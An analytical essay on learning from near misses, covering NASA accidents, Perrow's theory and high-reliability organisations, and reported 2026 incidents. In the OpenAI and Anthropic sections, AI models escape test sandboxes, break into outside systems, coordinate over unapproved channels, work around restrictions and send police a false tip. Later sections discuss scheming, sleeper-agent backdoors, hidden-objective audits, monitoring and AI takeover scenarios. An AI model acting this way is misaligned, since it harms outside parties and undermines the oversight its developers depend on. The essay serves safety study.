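The second shuttle lost was Columbia, in February 2003, after insulating foam broke off and damaged its wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, Harry Jones of NASA suggests that the success of the Apollo moon landings had made the agency overconfident and careless. That is hard to test, but NASA's response to the foam is an example of the process Vaughan described, and the agency had already had one such accident.

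### Experiments on lucky decisions

Controlled experiments can separate the quality of a decision from its outcome, which is hard to do with real accidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time, skipped a review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

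The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, which ended in success, a lucky escape or failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after the success and the lucky escape, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. An organisation that judges its managers this way will promote some of them because they were lucky.

In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive in conditions that might damage its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to drive, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An organisation that only asks its staff for probabilities might miss this change, because staff could give the same number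 as before and still act less carefully.

Feeling safer is sometimes reasonable, since a string of safe outcomes is evidence of lower risk when nobody knows the true rate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but it fits poorly with participants whose estimates of the probability had not changed.

The effect does not appear in every setting. *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling* found no reliable change in betting after near-losses, possibly because participants played many rounds of the same game and got used to close results. The effect also depends on how people see the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

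Managers can influence which of these descriptions people adopt. A study of NASA's safety climate, described in ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance.

### Learning from one accident or none

Organisations that have few serious accidents have little direct experience to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they can learn more. They can study a single event more closely, by recording more of what happened and collecting interpretations from people with different interests. They can also study events that almost happened. An airline with no collisions still has near collisions, and its staff can work out what would have happened if one of the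 pilots had reacted a second later.

March and colleagues observe that a near collision is ambiguous, because it is evidence both that pilots can get into danger and that they can get out of it. They also warn that members of an organisation may all agree on a lesson and be wrong, because a vivid story about one event can be convincing whether or not it identifies the real cause.

An organisation has to collect near misses before it can compare them. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that similar disasters recur because some organisations have no effective system for recording smaller incidents and so forget them. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* explains that in American nuclear power, a near miss is an event that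 raises the risk of core damage enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send an inspection team. Tying the term to an inspection makes it harder to recognise a near miss without acting on it.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, several small faults combined, and the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.

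Perrow doubts that adding safety devices solves the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thinks that an organisation cannot fully meet the needs of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens in a complex system, but tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows immediately.

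In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that seemed to avoid serious accidents in dangerous work. They observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, people follow the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. Crews also train constantly and report their own mistakes. A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

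The researchers chose these organisations for their good records, which may partly reflect luck. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a supporter can always reply that the accident has not happened yet. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, so Sagan expected the high-reliability account to fit better. But he found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a training tape contributed to a false report that Cuba had launched a missile. Military organisations often took such events as evidence that their safeguards worked.

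The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because a part with a known weakness failed after engineers had warned about it. High-reliability researchers do not claim that an aircraft carrier will never have a disaster. They studied organisations that had decades of practice with slowly changing equipment, and whose commanders would accept a day's delay over a missing tool. AI laboratories, by contrast, change their models every few weeks and compete to release them first. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it overruled testers who thought the updated model felt slightly off.

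### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to find solutions to the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report show that OpenAI had several chances to stop the models.

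| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who knew at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of how much this mattered |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders trace to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
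| July 4–6 | A shared software service fails, and responders find signs of a serious compromise | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| July 7 | No new alert | The same leaders | OpenAI restarted the evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
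| July 19–20 | A second kind of security alert inside OpenAI | Security staff | Stopped the evaluations and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

The May observation and the June alert concerned the same behaviour. By June 27, responders knew that agents were exchanging messages through a channel nobody had approved. Eight days later, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand why those messages mattered. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy more than the normalisation of deviance. NASA's engineers discussed the O-rings in formal reviews for years and persuaded themselves to accept the damage. At OpenAI, different people saw different parts of the problem and nobody combined what they knew.

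The July response also treated the incident as a security flaw. Staff removed the access that agents had gained and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps were sensible, but the models still tended to look for a way out when they could not solve a task, and within a day of the restart they had found another route to the internet.

Other signals were only in records that nobody had examined. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board were among those 198. Anyone could have counted the unsolved tasks in advance, but there was no obvious reason to consider them a safety problem.

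OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the investigators had used their knowledge of the incident to make their monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

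### Judging the decisions without hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure historical conflict and estimate the chances of various outcomes. Those who had been told that one of the outcomes had happened rated it as more likely than others did, even when they tried to answer as if they did not know.

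A timeline of warnings has the same effect on readers. Thinkers50's *Management In The Age Of Meltdowns* observes that the weeks before a major failure often contain smaller failures and near misses. Many weeks that end without a major failure contain them too, but people rarely write timelines of those weeks. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received in June, or how many led to nothing, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual the June 27 alert looked. Outsiders did not learn of that alert until late August. On July 29, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date when OpenAI realised its models were responsible as an open question.

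Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 200 alerts like this one comes before a serious incident, that pausing a run costs $20,000, and that a serious incident costs $20 million. Staff who always let the run continue will be right 199 times out of 200, but a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above 1 in 1,000. On these numbers, it would have been reasonable for the on-call staff to predict that no incident would follow, but wrong to let the run continue. They did not need to foresee a break-in at another company to justify a pause, because they knew that agents were doing something the evaluation did not allow, and stopping one run would have done little harm compared with the harm an uncontrolled agent might do.

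The restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents under test had seriously compromised one of the company's own systems. In its favour, OpenAI had found and fixed specific weaknesses, and its leaders lacked information that other staff had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post on the same day used the stronger wording "should have".

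Perrow's theory explains part of the incident. A shared service connected tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and the agents combined what they found in ways the company's staff had not expected. But the system was not tightly coupled early on. More than six weeks passed between the first observations and the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people plenty of time to act. An aircraft carrier crew that stops flights when a tool is missing would probably have stopped the evaluation in June.

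### A false tip to the police

OpenAI's disclosure served as a warning to other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that it prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet from a test environment. Anthropic later called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

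Before Anthropic announced these results on July 30, another incident had happened in a test unrelated to hacking. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, among other things, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

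On September 28, Anthropic found in its own test logs that Claude had submitted a false tip, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on Wednesday, October 7, and published a report two days later. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never reached an investigator.

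Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its AI model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police during a test, and the call to the police came nine days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) relays criticism of the company for taking two months to report the incident, but faster reporting rules would have saved at most nine of the 81 days. To save the rest, the company would have had to read its logs sooner or have software check them while the test was running.

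An organisation that looks only for repeats of the last accident can miss a different kind, even if it looks carefully. Anthropic had been checking logs that summer, but mainly for the kind of failure that OpenAI had just had. The July review covered cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a broader review, which used automated monitors to look for escapes and misconfigurations in tests of unreleased models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and it had not escaped from anything because the test gave it access to the web, so the tip fell outside both reviews.

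The October report also covered several other incidents, in which Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers, got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee, and submitted forms on a government website when they should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI named the same tendency as one of the causes of its incident. The harm in Philadelphia was tiny by comparison, but the pattern is useful evidence because two companies found it independently, in different models and different kinds of test.

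### New rules for stopping and reporting

Both companies have since made it easier to stop a test without first agreeing on what a warning means. OpenAI paused some of its training and promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning where models at or above a certain capability level use tools. If the monitor detects dangerous behaviour, it automatically pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

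This rule puts the burden of proof where Boisjoly thought it belonged. On June 27, responders established that the activity was real, then judged that it was not serious enough to stop the run. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause if it turns out to be real, so nobody has to predict what the agents will do next. How well this works depends on which alerts the company classes as severe.

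Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape from a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By the time it published the October report, the company had also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It said it was changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. It also notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

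Stricter rules also create more false alarms. If 19 out of 20 severe alerts are harmless, responders will feel pressure to clear the twentieth within the half hour, much as NASA kept waiving its own launch constraint. OpenAI plans to eventually have software shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Until then, it could check whether staff are dismissing alerts too readily by regularly re-examining a sample of the dismissed ones.

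## Can safety be learned by iteration when one failure may be final?

OpenAI and Anthropic could write new rules after their incidents because nothing irreparable had happened. If an AI system killed most people or took permanent control of the world, nobody would be able to write a postmortem. Researchers disagree about whether developers can learn to prevent such a failure by releasing models and fixing what goes wrong.

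### The argument against relying on trial and error

The general argument predates today's AI companies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides harms into endurable ones, which people can recover from or cope with, and terminal ones, which kill people or cripple them irreversibly. An existential risk is a threat of terminal harm to humanity. A conventional world war would not qualify, because humanity could endure it even though many people would die. People learned to manage wars, epidemics and car accidents by going through them many times. They can't learn to prevent human extinction that way, so Bostrom concludes that they have to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before one has happened.

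Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, later gave reasons to think that this applies to AI. Together with Bostrom's point, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible for humanity.
2. Developers will at some point build AI systems that are able to cause such a failure.
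3. People can correct a failure by trial and error only if they notice it and can still act afterwards.
4. The failures people notice in weaker systems will not teach them enough to make the more powerful systems safe.
5. Therefore, developers who rely on trial and error will not know how to make the first system of this kind safe before they build it.

The first three premises imply that trial and error cannot correct an irreversible failure once it has happened. That is nearly true by definition, and supporters of iteration accept it. The conclusion also needs the fourth premise, about how much people can learn from weaker systems, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

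### How small risks add up

If each release independently has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through 50 releases without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 100 releases, it is about 37%.

| Chance of irreversible failure per release | Survival after 50 releases | Survival after 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |
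| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% |

To have a 99% chance of surviving 100 releases, developers would need to keep the risk of disaster from each release to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, they would need 30,000 releases without a disaster to demonstrate that from the record alone. A short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Someone who initially considers a 1% risk per release and no risk at all equally likely should still give the 1% risk a probability of 38% after 50 releases without a disaster.

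These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the risk, and the calculation assumes that it stays constant. In practice, the outcome depends heavily on whether developers learn to reduce the risk faster than more powerful models increase it. Suppose the risk starts at 1%. If developers learn enough from smaller failures to cut it by a tenth with every release, they have about a 90% chance of never having an irreversible failure, however many models they release. If it instead grows by 2% of its current value with every release because the models become more powerful, the chance of avoiding an irreversible failure over 100 releases falls to about 4%.

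The calculation also assumes that each release carries an independent risk. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although this was physically impossible. Suppose a physicist in 1945 had put the chance at 1%. That uncertainty was about a single fact of nature, so once the first bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere, a hundred more of the same kind would have added no such risk. The total would have been 1%, not 63%.

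Some of the uncertainty about AI may be like this. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) gives the example of a developer who cannot tell whether a model is scheming, which means faking good behaviour to gain power later. Ordinary training might not produce schemers, in which case the developer would be safe without having solved the problem. But each new model differs from the last, so a good outcome with one is weaker evidence about the next than the first bomb test was about later bombs.

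### How iteration can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth looks for reasons why a design might seem fine when people try it and still lead to disaster. Two were already familiar: AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers cannot practise on anything similar, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks other ways of failing are more robust because they require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

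Iteration can fail when training makes a problem less visible. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours highly rated ones. The method fixes some faults, but it also selects for faults that raters overlook. GPT-4o's sycophancy partly fits this description, although the most blatant version was soon noticed.

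People may also not think to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, and shares the plans. The generator works as promised, but nobody asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing its output would not have led anyone to ask.

An AI could suggest which questions to ask, but people may be unable to check its advice. Wentworth compares these people to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to judge who is right. The lord could test the powder by making some, but that would mean following a stranger's instructions for making explosives.

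Some harms appear too slowly for a laboratory test to reveal them. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and damaged people's brains over decades. But the hazard was better known than this example suggests. Workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the public health experts Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson warned the following year about the danger to the public. People had some of the information they needed, but companies failed to act on it and governments allowed the product anyway. Countries eventually banned leaded petrol, so people did learn from this failure, though very late.

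The last route concerns goals that are hard to measure. Wentworth takes it from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else. A campaigner can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. An organisation that improves only what it can measure will get better at persuading Bob and may not notice that it has stopped helping him.

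Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived, and replies that killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology, so survival until now does not show that hiding problems is safe. Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where iteration fails, because humanity probably survives the others anyway. This conclusion overlooks cases like leaded petrol, where people saw the problem, knew how to fix it, and sold the product regardless.

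### What a good record can prove

*'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues against the idea that good behaviour so far is evidence of good behaviour later without any further theory. The essay is a dialogue about an investment fund that has paid back 144% of the original investment to every investor who withdrew after two years. The fund's spokesman says that only speculation about the manager's hidden motives could lead anyone to expect a different result for the next investors.

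Yudkowsky answers that the spokesman is speculating too. An honest manager who earns 20% a year would return 144% of a deposit after two years, since 1.2² = 1.44. A fraudster running a Ponzi scheme, who pays old investors with new investors' money, would pay the same to attract more deposits. If both were certain to pay, the payments do not change the odds that the manager is honest rather than a fraudster. An investor can judge only from other knowledge, such as how rarely anyone earns 20% every year.

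The essay then describes stages that AI might go through. In a simplified version, early models are too weak to have dangerous plans. Later ones talk openly about foolish plans, and companies train them to stop. More capable models have goals of their own, but training can still suppress the ones they reveal. The next models know what people want to see and hide goals that conflict with it. Finally, a model acts once it expects to win. Someone who watched only whether an AI had tried to destroy humanity would see no change until the last stage.

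This is a sound point about evidence, and the earlier arithmetic for models that recognise tests gave the same result, but it does not show that AI will go through these stages. One reviewer of the essay could find nobody who argued like the spokesman. Another pointed to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by Barnett and colleagues in November 2025. But as the first reviewer replied, Barnett and colleagues do engage with theory. They reason that if AIs had alien drives, their misbehaviour should mostly look alien, and they observe that it mostly looks human. This is an argument about what the evidence means, which is the kind Yudkowsky asks for. A critic can dispute both steps, for instance because an AI with alien goals would still use human language to persuade people.

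### The case for learning from experience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compares anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (recovering from errors and learning from them). He agrees that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually better. According to *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, resilience works because when very many people each take a small risk, some get hurt, but society learns what the hazards are before it commits itself to a response.

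Preventing a known risk can also lead to a larger unknown one. According to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record might lead people to use a substitute they know much less about. Suppose the old chemical harms one user in 100,000, and the new one harmed none of the 3,000 people it was tested on. By the rule of three, the new one could still harm one user in 1,000, a hundred times as many.

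Wildavsky's argument has an exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. So Wildavsky and Bostrom agree about what to do in such a case but would differ over how often it arises. The argument for many small risks also fits AI imperfectly. The mistakes people make are mostly separate when millions of them try different tools, but if they all use one company's model, a single hidden fault can affect them together, as CrowdStrike's file did.

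OpenAI has made the best-known case for iteration in AI. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for very broadly capable AI, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers should practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, and OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it expects lessons from each to help with the next. It adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner.

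In the same document, OpenAI writes that it does not assume current training methods will produce safe behaviour by default, and that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, and might instead test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools they help to create.

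According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, read the document as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a rule would always lead to release when a failure gives no early evidence. Brundage also objected to the document's account of OpenAI's history. The company had released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with smaller versions, so it was already learning from deployment while being cautious.

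*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) states the underlying assumption more exactly. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, developers could test their safety methods on each generation and find flaws before the stakes rise much further.

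This assumption relates capability to inputs, not to time. Suppose each tenfold increase in inputs raises a model's score on some dangerous skill by 10 points, and developers need three months to find and fix a problem. If inputs grow tenfold every year, the score will rise 2.5 points in those three months. If AI systems speed up research so much that inputs grow tenfold every month, it will rise 30 points, although the curve relating score to inputs is as smooth as before. Shah and colleagues allow for such an acceleration, so their plan also requires safety work to speed up.

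### Succeeding the first time and learning beforehand

In a widely read 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thinks people would work out the answer within a hundred years if they could go back in time four years after each failure and try again. Without retries, they have to identify and solve every essential problem in advance, with nobody able to tell them which problems are essential.

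In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for understanding a network's internals, and test whether they meet those standards.

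Yudkowsky does not hold the extreme form of the second claim, and writes in the 2022 list that "We can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". The remaining dispute is over how much of that information will still apply to more powerful ones. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capabilities that changes how AI systems behave. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities rise gradually, so that no safety method ever has to work across a drastic jump.

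Christiano also doubts that a dangerous system could arrive without noticeable predecessors. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that hold back. A system that could design devastating new technology would therefore follow others that had done something slightly less impressive. And developers can study deception in advance. They need to solve it to see the other problems, which they can then work on in the usual way.

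The two sides also disagree about how easily answers can be checked. Christiano writes that in virtually every domain, verifying a solution is much easier than finding one, while the medieval lord in Wentworth's gunpowder example could not verify even a simple claim. But the lord could have safely learned that gunpowder is dangerous by burning a pinch of it, so the example supports Wentworth only if the AI's proposals cannot be tested on a small scale.

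Christiano thinks iteration makes the scientific problem manageable but leaves a very hard institutional one, because people have to choose to do the experiments and to stop if the results are bad. He doubts commercial failure will force companies to solve alignment in time, because he expects them to be able to build valuable products without solving it. He also thinks no current plan is likely to work without a lot of modification along the way.

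Carlsmith separates the two claims with examples. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because poison would leave no chance to learn. Few people worry, because they have good reason to think the water is safe. Engineers also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. They had practised every part they could in less dangerous conditions, and two months earlier Apollo 10 had flown to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Carlsmith suspects that the real worry about AI is that nobody will be able to rehearse like this, for example because an AI would work to defeat the rehearsal.

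Carlsmith then asks when a critical try would occur, and identifies it with the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they try. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do. There are four versions:

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
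| Coordination | Several AIs working together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs that seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Hardest to avoid, because blocking coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs that seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

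The last row is a case where ordinary iteration could work even though the final outcome would be irreversible. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to contain the first and learn from it. They would not have that time if a war or a natural disaster led a hundred AIs to try to escape in the same week. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI has a unilateral advantage. But the obvious way to restrain a powerful AI is with other powerful AIs, which might together have the advantage that none of them has alone.

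Even careful iteration might have poor odds of success. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), alignment researcher Max Harms describes such an attempt. His scenario starts with an AI that is roughly as capable as a thousand fast, very clever people and mostly accepts correction from its developers. The developers read its thoughts, set traps for it, and have specialists study its internals. Harms asks whether they could gradually improve the AI until it was fully corrigible, meaning that it would reliably let people correct it or shut it down.

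Harms estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability ruins the plan, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about what corrigibility means does. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms calls this thinking out loud. The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each danger had an 80% chance of ruining the plan, the chance of success would be less than 1%. Harms and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail and that trying it would be reckless. They disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

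In their exchange below the essay, Harms and Wentworth disagree about what can be inferred from an AI's behaviour. Harms expects the AI to search its own mind for schemes and problems. Wentworth objects that training can reward only the appearance of such a search, and that faking one may be easier than carrying it out. Harms compares the AI to an algebra student and argues that after enough varied tests, with no way to cheat, a teacher can reasonably conclude that the student understands algebra. Wentworth answers that people who measure one thing as evidence of another usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore the measurement.

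That advice seems too strong as a general rule, since indirect measurement works in most sciences. Wentworth does allow that fields can make progress when enough customers can recognise a bad product. This fairly describes why metric-driven engineering works for an online shop, and why it may not work for an AI whose customers cannot tell whether it is safe.

### Planting a failure on purpose

The strongest practical reply to the argument against iteration is that researchers can deliberately build a dangerous kind of model while it is still too weak to do harm, and test whether their methods detect it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

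Researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, then trained it to act on most of these preferences and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also began to act on preferences it had only read about in the documents. This suggests it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

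Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. In a follow-up by researchers who already knew the objective, the model sometimes revealed it when made to write the user's side of a conversation, because it had been trained to conceal the objective mainly in its role as an assistant.

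The experiment shows that a developer can sometimes find a hidden objective that an outsider would miss, but it tested only one objective in one model. Even if the three successful teams had each found a different objective, three successes in three trials would be compatible with missing up to 63% of such objectives, because a method that finds only 37% of them would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The task was also easier than a real one might be, because the training data contained documents describing the odd preferences. An objective that arose by accident would probably have no such documents.

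In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate how many bugs remain in a program by planting known ones. Suppose engineers plant 100 bugs, and testers who don't know about them find 80 of those and 40 others. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have also found 80% of the real bugs, so there are 40/0.8 = 50 in total and 10 are still hidden. But the same test results are also consistent with real bugs being only half as easy to find, in which case the testers have found 40% of them and 60 are still hidden.

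The auditing experiment depends on the same assumption. If the detectors miss a planted objective, the developer learns that they can fail. If they find it, the developer still has to argue that an accidental objective would be about as easy to find. A more capable model that knew about these methods might be harder to audit. Researchers can narrow the gap between the test and a real case by planting many kinds of objective, having people who don't know the detection methods design them, and training models to resist the audit, but these steps don't give them a way to include a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

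Researchers can also plant a failure in a model to test whether safety training removes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained against other prompts that brought it out, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. This is the hidden problem that Wentworth had predicted. It also fits what Christiano had in mind, because researchers discovered it in a laboratory without waiting for a disaster.

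### Making failures easier to survive

Another approach is to make society better able to recover, so that fewer failures are final. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which would give institutions time to reform.

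Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that safety concerns slow the use of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals could discover these failures and respond, which supports iteration, but the case is equally a reason for caution about tests.

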